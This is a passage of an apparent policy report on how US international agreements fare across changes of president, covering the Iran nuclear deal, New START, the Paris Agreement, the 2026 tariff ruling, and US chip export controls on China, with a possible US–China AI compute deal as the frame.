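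This pattern fits the theory that polarized parties make consent harder to obtain and leave presidents with weaker forms. It also complicates Nyarko's comparison, because if presidents turn to weak forms when the country is divided, the division itself may be why those agreements end sooner, and putting the same agreement into a treaty might not make it last longer. But the pattern does not prove that polarization was the cause. Polarization rose over the same decades in which the Cold War ended and the old nuclear rivalry changed, and 86 agreements are too few to separate these influences with much confidence.

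The president's party had no significant effect on whether the United States made nuclear agreements, brought them into force or ended them. Republican control of government made ratification less likely, although many people who work on nuclear policy believe that new agreements need Republican governments, presumably because Republicans can bring reluctant colleagues along. Practitioners say that Democrats are reluctant to build up military leverage before negotiating, while Republicans will build it but are reluctant to negotiate.

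The Senate mattered most at ratification. Democrats won the November 2026 midterms and will control both houses of Congress for the last two years of Trump's term, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). A compute deal written as a treaty would still need votes from both parties to reach two thirds of the Senate.

### What the tariff ruling did to trade deals

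In 2025, Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which set up a major test of the courts' power over American trade policy. The 1977 law allows a president to "regulate" imports and exports during a declared emergency, but no president had used it for tariffs before. The total rate on most Chinese goods briefly reached 145%. Trump then offered lower rates to countries that made concessions. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House’s plan B on tariffs can give it all* (2026) counts eight agreements on reciprocal trade and ten framework deals concluded by early March 2026.

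After small businesses and twelve states sued over the tariffs, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Its main reason was that a tariff is a tax, and Congress does not normally delegate its power to tax by authorizing a president to "regulate" something. Three of the six justices in the majority added that a president needs especially clear permission from Congress for a decision of such economic importance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) stresses that the ruling did not affect tariffs imposed under other laws.

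*Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* (Wiseman, 2026) reported that the government had to refund importers. As in the steel tariff example, those who paid had good reason to sue. Countries whose older trade agreements the tariffs had overridden also benefited, but only as a side effect. The judges were enforcing the limits Congress had set on the president, and would have reached the same result without those agreements.

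The ruling removed much of what countries with new deals had gained from their concessions. In October 2025, Malaysia had accepted a 19% tariff and made concessions to avoid a higher one and to get zero tariffs on selected goods worth about $5.2 billion a year. After the ruling, Trump used another law to impose a temporary 10% tariff on all countries, whether or not they had a deal. This weakened the reason for keeping politically sensitive concessions (The New Indian Express, *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). In March, Malaysia's trade minister called the agreement "null and void".

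But Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington and was waiting for its next move, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026). The European Union kept its deal and gave final approval in June to cuts in its tariffs on American goods, but it added protections for itself, according to Law360's *EU Implements US Trade Deal, With Safeguards*. Losing the legal basis for a deal therefore changed what it was worth to partners, and they responded differently, but it didn't force them to leave.

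The president also rebuilt much of the tariff program the Court had struck down. A trade court ruled against the temporary replacement tariffs in May, but The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026) notes that an appeals court suspended that narrow ruling. The tariffs expired in July after 150 days. On November 25 the administration proposed new tariffs on 14 economies under a law that requires an investigation and public hearings.

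| Economy | Tariff the Court struck down | Tariff proposed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 20% | 20% |
| European Union | 15% | 15% |
| Japan | 15% | 15% |
| Malaysia | 19% | 18% |
| Singapore | 10% | 20%, or 10% after further negotiation |
| Vietnam | 20% | 35%, or 20% with a trade agreement |

Justice Brett Kavanaugh predicted in dissent that the ruling against the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) tariffs might not constrain presidents much, since other laws could justify most of the same tariffs. The law firm Hunton considers the new legal basis, Section 301, more durable because of the procedure it requires (*USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs*, 2026). Congress could pass a law to restrict the president, but Trump would almost certainly veto it.

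Chip controls are even less exposed to this kind of ruling. The emergency law explicitly allows a president to prohibit exports, and the Court did not question that power, so a president who wanted to stop chip sales to China would not need to stretch the law as Trump did with tariffs. A compute deal would face more legal risk if it required American companies to pay the government a share of their chip sales, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. If a court struck down that payment, Washington might lose one of its reasons for allowing the sales, and China could lose access to the chips.

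## US agreements that met a change of president

Averages over thousands of agreements tell us little about the few that resemble a compute deal, so this section follows some of those few through a change of president. In each case, the United States either made an agreement with a rival or promised to restrain itself, and a president of the other party later inherited the commitment. The section includes agreements that survived as well as those that collapsed, because people tend to remember the collapses, and a list drawn up from memory would make American promises look less reliable than they are.

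| Agreement | Form on the American side | Inherited by | What that president did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, on nuclear weapons (Soviet Union, 1979) | Treaty the Senate never approved | Reagan | Kept within its main limits until 1986 |
| Uranium purchases (Russia, 1993) | Executive agreement | George W. Bush | Kept it |
| Agreed Framework (North Korea, 1994) | Political commitment | George W. Bush | Stopped fuel deliveries in 2002 |
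| New START, on nuclear weapons (Russia, 2010) | Article II treaty | Trump | Kept it but did not extend it |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Political commitment | Trump | Left in 2018 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Executive agreement | Trump | Left in 2020 |
| Phase One trade deal (China, 2020) | Executive agreement | Biden | Kept it |

Four of the seven were still operating at the end of the inheriting president's first term, but 57% is an unreliable estimate of such agreements' chance of surviving. Even for a random sample of seven, the 95% confidence interval would run from 18% to 90%. These seven are not a random sample, because nobody has a complete list of agreements that meet the two conditions and historians write most about the dramatic ones. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, Bush kept the Agreed Framework going for almost two years, and North Korea was cheating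 on it.

A few cases can still show how promises survive or fail, because in each one we can check whether anyone could have stopped the president, what reason the president gave, and whether the partner had kept its side. SALT II shows that legal form alone does not determine whether a president observes an agreement. The Senate had never approved it and Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it, yet he observed its main limits for more than five years, partly because his military advisers thought the Soviet Union could add warheads faster than the United States could.

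### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. Iran had to act first, so before the relief began in January 2016 it shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia, removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor with concrete.

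President Obama made the American promise to Iran in the weakest of the four legal forms. *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht 2015) quotes a letter in which the department called the deal a set of political commitments, neither signed nor legally binding. Existing laws allowed a president to waive the sanctions, so Obama could deliver the relief without new legislation, and a successor could take it back the same way. The department argued that the deal's success would depend on verification and on Iran's knowledge that Washington could reimpose sanctions. The ability to reimpose them made the threat against Iranian cheating more credible, but it also made Iran's relief less secure if it complied.

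Republican senators had pointed out the weakness before the deal existed. In March 2015, 47 of the 54 signed an open letter that Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas organized and addressed to Iran's leaders. They warned that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen", and that Obama would leave office in January 2017 while most of the senators would stay well beyond that, perhaps for decades (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter to the Leaders*).

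*GOP Letter and Responses*, a collection from the United States Institute of Peace, includes the Iranian and American replies. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, insisted that a new administration inherits its predecessor's obligations and that revoking the deal would violate international law. He also thought the letter cast doubt on thousands of other American executive agreements. Vice President Joe Biden called the letter's message false. He noted that presidents had recognized the government in Beijing and settled the Iran hostage crisis without congressional approval. Both commitments survived the change from Carter to Reagan.

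The senators' forecast proved more accurate than Biden's, although their opposition helped make it come true. Kenneth Schultz had argued that an open opposition helps foreigners judge a democracy's threats, and in this case the senators helped Iran judge whether the US would keep the deal. Iran knew the deal might not outlast Obama and accepted it anyway, much as Qaddafi had accepted his. One likely reason is that Iran could sell more oil and recover frozen money almost immediately.

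Congress then gave itself a formal role by requiring a review before the president could waive or suspend sanctions that Congress had imposed, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Corker’s Bipartisan Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act Passes Senate 98 to 1*. But the law left opponents to gather the votes to stop the deal, whereas a treaty's supporters must gather the votes to approve it. A treaty would have needed 67 votes if all 100 senators voted. Under the review law, Obama needed only 34 senators to uphold a veto of any resolution against the deal, or 41 to prevent a vote on one.

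Forty-two senators sided with President Obama on the Iran nuclear deal, so the attempt to bring a disapproval resolution to a vote fell two short of the necessary 60 (Werner and Riechmann 2015, *Iran nuclear deal survives after Democrats block disapproval vote*). The House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal, but that vote had no legal effect. The review period ended on September 17 without Congress blocking the deal (Arms Control Association, *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*).

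Lisa Martin expected legislative involvement to make promises more credible, but in this case Congress's involvement showed that majorities in both houses opposed the promise. Myrick notes that many people in the White House at first expected moderate Republicans to support a deal, but the issue became more partisan as the 2016 Republican primaries approached.

*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) blames the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal on the form the Obama administration chose for it. The administration did not submit the deal as a treaty, negotiate a procedure for congressional approval in advance, or even sign it. These choices made withdrawal easier. But 58 senators opposed the deal, so the Senate would not have approved it as a treaty, and the realistic alternative was probably a different deal or none.

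### Withdrawal while Iran complied

To keep the American side of the deal, a president had to renew the sanctions waivers every few months. The president also had to decide every 90 days, under the review law, whether to certify Iran's compliance. President Trump, who had called the deal a disaster during the campaign, certified Iran's compliance twice in 2017 and kept renewing the waivers on the advice of senior officials. In October he refused to certify it a third time. Congress then had 60 days to reimpose sanctions by simple majorities, but the Republicans who controlled both houses let the deadline pass.

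Trump withdrew the US from the Iran nuclear deal on May 8, 2018. In March, Yukiya Amano, head of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspection agency, had told its governing board that Iran was implementing its commitments and that inspectors had reached every site they needed to visit. He confirmed again on May 9 that Iran was complying (Amano 2018, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement*). Trump objected to the deal itself, including the expiry of its limits and its failure to cover missiles, so more verification would not have kept the US in it.

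The law offered Iran little protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018) concluded that, if the deal was a political commitment, past practice suggested the president could withdraw on his own, and that he also had the authority to reimpose the sanctions. Zarif had relied partly on the UN Security Council resolution endorsing the deal. It clearly lifted the UN's own sanctions, but it only "calls upon" states to support the deal more generally, and lawyers disagree about whether that phrase creates an obligation. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* argues that Congress should take part in the decision to leave even political agreements like this one, but nobody made Trump involve Congress.

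The five other powers all stayed in the deal, but that did not preserve its benefits either. After a wind-down period of 90 to 180 days, the United States reimposed penalties on foreign companies that did business with Iran. European resistance to such penalties had worked before, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 1982 the United States withdrew export rules meant to block a Soviet gas pipeline, and in 1997 it agreed to waive parts of its sanctions on Cuba and Iran. In 2018 the European Union again forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, but many large ones left Iran because they had more to lose in the American market. Extra signatories therefore help only if they can supply the promised benefit without American cooperation.

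Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for about a year after the US withdrew, then began to exceed them in steps. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Iran could respond to the American breach this way because it could rebuild much of what it had given up. China could not recover training time it lost under a compute deal.

### The attempt to revive the deal

Biden had promised to return to the deal, and talks began in April 2021. Iran wanted a legally binding commitment that the United States would not leave again. American negotiators found the request understandable but said they could not bind the next administration. Responsible Statecraft (2021) also reported that Biden would not commit to keeping sanctions lifted for the rest of his own term, even if Iran complied. The Constitution does not explain that refusal. Later, in October 2021, a joint statement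 with European leaders noted Biden's commitment to stay in full compliance as long as Iran did, which partly met Iran's request.

By March 2022 the negotiators had a nearly complete text, with a schedule designed to limit each side's risk. After a 60-day review by both legislatures, Iran would cap its most sensitive nuclear work for 45 days while the United States let it sell some oil. Both would then undo their remaining breaches over another 60 days. According to the International Crisis Group's *Is Restoring the Iran Nuclear Deal Still Possible?* (2022), Washington also agreed to give companies longer than 90 to 180 days to leave Iran if sanctions returned. Such a notice period reduces the partner's losses if a later president withdraws, but it cannot prevent the withdrawal.

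Iran wanted more because some benefits depend on how long people expect a deal to last. One of its negotiators told International Crisis Group that nobody would invest without guarantees that outlasted Biden's presidency. For example, a refinery that costs 100 and earns 20 a year would need five years to pay for itself, so an investor who expects sanctions to return after three will stay away even while the deal is in force. Oil sales bring in money much sooner, and one economist calculated that Iran would benefit even if the relief ended in 2025. AI chips are more like oil sales, because a delivered chip is useful at once. But a Chinese company deciding whether to base years of work on American chips would face the same problem as the refinery investor.

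Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, asked Congress to make a "political statement" supporting the deal. He argued that after 2018 Iranians could not accept a head of state's word as a guarantee, according to Financial Tribune. He evidently saw some value in congressional support even without a binding vote. But in May 2022 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a nonbinding resolution opposing one of Iran's demands, the removal of its Revolutionary Guards from the American list of terrorist organizations.

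Doubt about American promises was only one reason the talks failed. Russia delayed them in March by demanding exemptions from the sanctions it faced over Ukraine. Iran also wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into nuclear material at undeclared sites. Iran's government had changed in 2021, and the Arms Control Association's *Will Domestic Politics Trump Nonproliferation in Stalled Iran Deal?* argues that Trump's withdrawal had made the Iranian politicians who championed the original deal look naive. Rivals in Tehran could say the same of anyone who signed again. A Chinese official who recommended a compute deal would take a similar risk.

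### What could have held the deal together

The theory that voters punish broken promises fits this case poorly. Trump had promised to leave the agreement, and there is no sign that leaving did him much political harm. Voters did later punish Republicans over Iran, but they seem to have been reacting to the war and its costs, not to the breach, which came nearly eight years before the war began. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* reports that after the party lost both houses in November 2026, Vice President JD Vance said the war was among the reasons, and Trump acknowledged that voters "didn't like the war".

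The veto-player theory explains more. Congress would not back the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, but it did not end the deal when Trump gave it the chance in 2017. The deal lasted until May 2018, when Trump stopped renewing the waivers that kept sanctions suspended. If a statute had provided the sanctions relief without requiring waivers, congressional inaction might have protected it. A compute deal that depended on renewed chip licenses would have the same weakness, because a president could end it by not renewing them.

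The Iran deal also lacked organized American interests to defend it. Its sanctions relief mostly allowed foreign companies to trade with Iran, while a separate American embargo still kept out nearly all US firms. Boeing was an exception and lost large aircraft orders when the US withdrew, but it said it would follow the government's lead. Chipmakers would probably fight harder for a compute deal.

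McGillivray and Smith theorize that states punish individual leaders, so cooperation should resume once the offender leaves office. Iran did negotiate with Biden, but it wanted protection against whoever came after him and refused to meet American officials directly. Its behavior fits better with Renshon and colleagues' finding that observers attach reputations to countries as well as leaders. This evidence is weaker because the talks also faced other obstacles.

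Later events showed that an American promise can fail without a change of president. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum with Iran to end the war and start 60 days of talks on a broader agreement. The memorandum would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The Treasury waived the oil sanctions, then revoked the waiver in response to attacks on ships about three weeks after the memorandum took effect, according to Del Valle and Dymova's *US-Iran peace agreement in limbo after renewed strikes, sanctions*. Each government accused the other of violating the ceasefire. The memorandum lapsed in August, and The Indian Express' *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (2026) cites an analysis that found violations of nearly all of the memorandum's 14 points.

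The 2015 review law did little to change this. It still covers any nuclear agreement with Iran and requires the president to send one to Congress within five days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say*. But in Jewish Insider's *Some senators say Iran deal can skip Congress — for now* (2026), some Republican senators called the memorandum a framework for further talks and said it needed no vote. The Free Press' *The Iran Deal Trump Can’t Legally Make* argued that the law barred the waivers until Congress had reviewed the agreement, but doubted that any institution would make the president comply. On November 20, Trump said Iran had still not offered a deal he could accept, according to JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026).

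### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The 1994 Agreed Framework failed in a different way, because Congress had to fund it every year. North Korea froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant under inspection. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two reactors less suited to making weapons, with a target date of 2003, and for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. It also promised to move toward normal relations. President Clinton did not ask Congress to approve the framework. Republicans won both houses a few weeks after the deal, and many of them considered it a reward for blackmail.

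They attached conditions to the money, and the fuel often arrived late. This is the problem Martin described, in which a president who bypasses legislators later needs their money. Work on the reactors fell years behind, partly because of funding disputes and partly because North Korea provoked crises, as when it landed a submarine in South Korea in 1996. Clinton eased some sanctions only in 2000. The framework nevertheless remained in force throughout.

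Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. George W. Bush took office in 2001 with advisers who disliked the framework. In 2002 he refused to certify that North Korea was complying, but he waived the legal requirement so that funding could continue. That October, American officials confronted North Korea with their evidence of enrichment. The fuel deliveries stopped in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

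The change of president mattered mainly because it changed the response to cheating. Unlike Trump in 2018, Bush could point to a real violation. But John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that the intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the framework. A president who valued the plutonium freeze might have tried to keep it while negotiating over enrichment, though it is impossible to know whether that would have worked. The episode suggests that a compute deal should say in advance what happens after a partial violation, since an administration that wants to leave will otherwise treat any violation as grounds for ending the whole deal.

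### New START

New START had much stronger support. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The Senate approved it 71 to 26 in December 2010, with 13 Republicans in favor. To win votes, Obama had backed plans to spend about $85 billion over a decade on the American nuclear weapons complex, the kind of side payment that can persuade a reluctant veto player.

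Trump called the treaty one-sided, but he never left it. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, and inspections continued until the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Trump could have withdrawn on three months' notice despite the Senate vote, and he did leave the Open Skies Treaty after giving six months' notice. The treaty may have survived mainly because the military valued the information from inspections and the limits hardly interfered with American plans.

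Other arms treaties support this caution. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses by 88 to 2 and the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5. Republican presidents signed both treaties, and Democratic presidents kept them. Two later Republicans then withdrew, George W. Bush from the first in 2002 because he wanted to build defenses against countries other than Russia, and Donald Trump from the second in 2019 after Russia had violated it. Wide Senate support and a president from the signer's party therefore did not keep the US in either treaty once that president thought its disadvantages were too great.

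New START was due to expire on February 5, 2021, 16 days after Biden took office, and Trump had left without agreeing on an extension with Russia. Biden agreed to the full five-year extension that the treaty allowed, which needed no new Senate vote. If the treaty had expired a month earlier, it would have lapsed before he took office. Negotiators of a compute deal could choose an expiry date a few months after an inauguration. This would give a new president who supported the deal time to renew it, but would also let one who opposed it end it by doing nothing.

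Russia did more damage to the treaty than the United States did. In 2022 it refused to let inspections resume, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russian participation, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, but the United States could no longer check compliance in the same way. The treaty expired in February 2026 because it could be extended only once.

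### The Paris Agreement

Trump was first elected four days after the Paris Agreement took effect on November 4, 2016 (Congressional Research Service, *Can the President Withdraw from the Paris Agreement?*, 2016). Obama had joined without submitting it to Congress because he expected nearly all Republicans and some Democrats to reject it (Myrick, *America Is Back—but for How Long?*, 2021). The United States has since left, rejoined and left again.

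Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but a country could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to wait another year to leave. The exit became final on November 4, 2020, the day after Trump lost the election. Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left only a year later, in January 2026.

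The United States belonged to the Paris Agreement for about 8.9 of the agreement's first ten years, but presidents who wanted to be in it held office for only about 4.2. For much of its membership under a president who wanted to leave, the country had stopped working toward its emissions target, which was never legally binding. The exit clause delayed withdrawal but did not keep the United States working toward the target. A long notice period in a compute deal would be more useful if it required Washington to keep issuing licenses until the withdrawal took effect.

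The withdrawal from Paris was also easy for a new president to undo. Biden could rejoin within weeks because other countries had kept the agreement going and lost little by readmitting the United States. A deal between two rivals would have no other members to keep it going if one left, so the Iranian talks are a better guide to how hard it would be to restart.

### How China and Russia kept comparable promises

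These failures would count against democracy only if autocracies did better. China's clearest recent test is the Phase One trade deal, which Trump and Chinese officials signed in January 2020. China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought 58% of the total it had committed to, less than the 2017 baseline. It came closest on farm goods, at 83%.

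Some of the shortfall had innocent causes. The pandemic disrupted trade and travel within weeks of the signing, and Boeing had few aircraft to deliver because regulators had grounded its best-selling model. The targets were also unrealistic from the start. China did carry out other parts of the deal, such as allowing foreign companies to own financial firms outright. But China had the same leader when it made the promise and when it missed the target. The United States changed presidents halfway through, and the new president kept the deal and most of the tariffs it allowed.

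China's promises of restraint have a mixed record too. In 2015 Xi Jinping and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese attacks for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms and a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after 1997. Britain says China has been in breach since Beijing imposed a national security law there in 2020, but China denies this. Policy changed although the same party stayed in power, as in Gorbachev's Soviet Union.

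Russia has broken some of its promises outright. In 1994 it promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil, but in 2014 it seized Crimea. That same year, the United States concluded that Russia had tested a missile banned by the 1987 treaty. But Russia met New START's limits on time, under close inspection. Verification may have helped, although Russia might also have found those limits easy to accept.

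On this evidence, neither China nor Russia has been clearly more reliable than the United States. The countries differ more in when their promises fail. In all three American failures in the table, the inheriting president announced a withdrawal or stopped performing within two years of taking office. A partner can prepare for that by arranging to have little outstanding when a new president takes office. Putin's suspension of New START and China's action in Hong Kong would have been harder to prepare for because their timing was less predictable.

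The uranium purchases most closely resembled the trade at the center of a compute deal, and they succeeded. Under the 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tons of highly enriched uranium from its weapons program and sold it as fuel for American power plants. Deliveries continued for twenty years, through changes of president in both countries. At their peak, they supplied about half the fuel for American reactors, which gave utilities a reason to defend them. Disputes over price and over who could sell the leftover natural uranium interrupted shipments in the late 1990s, but the governments settled them. American monitors could visit the Russian plants. Russia was paid as it delivered, so either side could have stopped at any point without having given up much uncompensated.

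## US chip policy and US–China talks in December 2026

The United States bought Russian uranium for twenty years under a single agreement, but no agreement governs American chip sales to China. Presidents have used their existing licensing powers to change the rules on those sales at least nine times since October 2022. By early December 2026, however, Congress was close to writing some of the limits into law.

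### How often the rules changed, and under whom

The Biden administration imposed the first broad chip export controls in October 2022 and extended them a year later in rules that included the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* describes another round in December 2024, when the government also added 140 entities to its trade blacklist. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

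In the table, "agency" means the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules and issues licenses. The last column shows whether another party had taken power between a policy's adoption and its change.

| Date | Change | Who made it | Effect | New party in power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips for China | Agency, under Biden | Tighter | First rule |
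| October 2023 | Controls extended | Agency, under Biden | Tighter | No |
| December 2024 | More limits on chips and chipmaking equipment | Agency, under Biden | Tighter | No |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule issued | Agency, under Biden | Tighter | No |
| April 2025 | License required for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China | Agency, under Trump | Tighter | Yes |
| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule dropped | Agency, under Trump | Looser | Yes |
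| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Trump and agency | Looser | No |
| December 2025 | Sales of the stronger H200 allowed, with licenses | Trump, then agency by rule | Looser | Yes, 11 months earlier |
| November 2026 | Licenses required for overseas data centers serving Chinese companies | Agency, on orders from the Treasury and National Security Council | Tighter | No |
| December 2026 | Three chip bills cleared for the defense bill, not yet passed | Congress | Tighter | No |

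Power changed parties only once in this period, and the new administration kept most of Biden's controls on China. It dropped the Diffusion Rule within four months, as one might expect after a change of party. But in July 2025 it also reversed its own restriction on the H20, which it had imposed three months earlier.

The other two reversals are harder to classify. The ban on the H200 came from Biden's rules, but Trump's administration enforced it for almost a year before lifting it. The November 2026 rule can be read as closing a loophole, but it also restored some of the overseas licensing that the administration had given up with the Diffusion Rule. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) compares the two rules in its title. Depending on how strictly one counts, then, between one and three of the four reversals were of an administration's own policy. All four happened under Trump, while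 Biden's administration only tightened controls, so the record may reflect one president more than American institutions.

The H200 decision shows how quickly the policy could change. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spent months preparing restrictions and believed Trump agreed with them. Then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, phoned Trump to recommend the sales, and the White House told officials to scrap their plans, according to Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*. A foreign government watching the parties' positions or the election calendar would have had no warning of the reversal.

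Permission to sell has led to little trade. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, but none had shipped. H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Nvidia has since stopped those sales. According to The Straits Times, Bessent told CNBC that Chinese customers were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. It is therefore unclear how much Beijing would give up for access to chips of this class.

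### The November rule on overseas data centers

A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may still be able to rent one in another country. Since November 19, 2026, anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data center outside the United States has needed a license if they know the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, as well as the foreign subsidiaries of all these companies.

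The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 and H200 can each perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold comes to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar threshold of about 750 chips. This is low, since the largest AI data centers hold hundreds of thousands. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several linked sites, because the rule counts those sites together.

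If a data center won't identify its customers, the rule presumes that the chip supplier knows a license is required. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain one or face "future export restrictions". Computing that only runs commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is excepted. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion, although most shipments to American companies there are exempt.

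The agency will consider applications for the data centers case by case, so none of this amounts to a ban. Legal 500 notes that the agency has not explained what it will take into account, so the government could approve most applications or almost none without changing the rule. The rule took effect before the public could comment on it, but the agency will accept comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

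The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which is unusual. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had seen merit in Huang's argument that Chinese companies should stay dependent on American chips, while Bessent and Rubio wanted to limit those companies' access to the chips. The turn in November therefore probably reflects a change in which officials had the president's support.

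### The three bills in Congress

Three bills would make parts of this policy harder for a president to change. Their sponsors attached them to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line, which is one generation ahead of the H200. Trump already opposes those sales, so the ban would initially just write his policy into law. Before allowing exports of less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify that they would not reduce American supply or give unauthorized users remote access, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a copy of the sponsor's announcement. The department could no longer give blanket approvals. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export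 controls in defense bill* reports that the White House added language on overseas data centers.

Accounts differ on how long the ban would last. The Senate's July version set 18 months. On December 1, Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban in a revised version, but three days later Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland wrote that the ban was meant to last at least 18 months. Her account is later and describes the bill that congressional leaders had just cleared. If an 18-month ban began when Trump signed the bill in late December 2026, it would expire in June 2028, more than four months before the presidential election. Trump or Congress would then have to decide whether to continue it.

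An earlier House version would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licenses by enacting a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The president can veto such a resolution, so the power would have been weak against a president determined to allow the sales.

The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on November 30 Nvidia said it would require some overseas customers to use its tracking software. Under the MATCH Act, the United States would first ask allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. If they refused, it would apply its own controls to their companies. Negotiators softened one part of the bill so that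 the Dutch manufacturer ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission, instead of having to stop.

On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott gave the bills the last approval they needed to enter the final defense package. The same day, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the procedure for a vote on a larger bill that might carry the package. Thune hoped to release the text that weekend and hold the vote the following week, before government funding ran out on December 11 (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). As of December 4, neither chamber had passed the final defense bill and the text was not public, so it was still uncertain whether the bill would let the president waive the chip ban, for instance as part of an agreement with China. A separate dispute over money for the Iran war could delay the package.

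The bills had come further than their predecessor, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate included that act in its defense bill in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final bill. This fits the argument that organized companies can protect trade that most voters never think about.

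Nvidia's influence has since weakened. In November Huang admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. American intelligence officials reportedly believed the executive was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned, then returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. The White House has signaled that it will support some of the new measures, although industry groups still oppose them. Chipmakers lost their ability to block restrictions within a year, so a partner should be cautious about counting on them to defend a compute deal.

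### What Trump and Xi agreed

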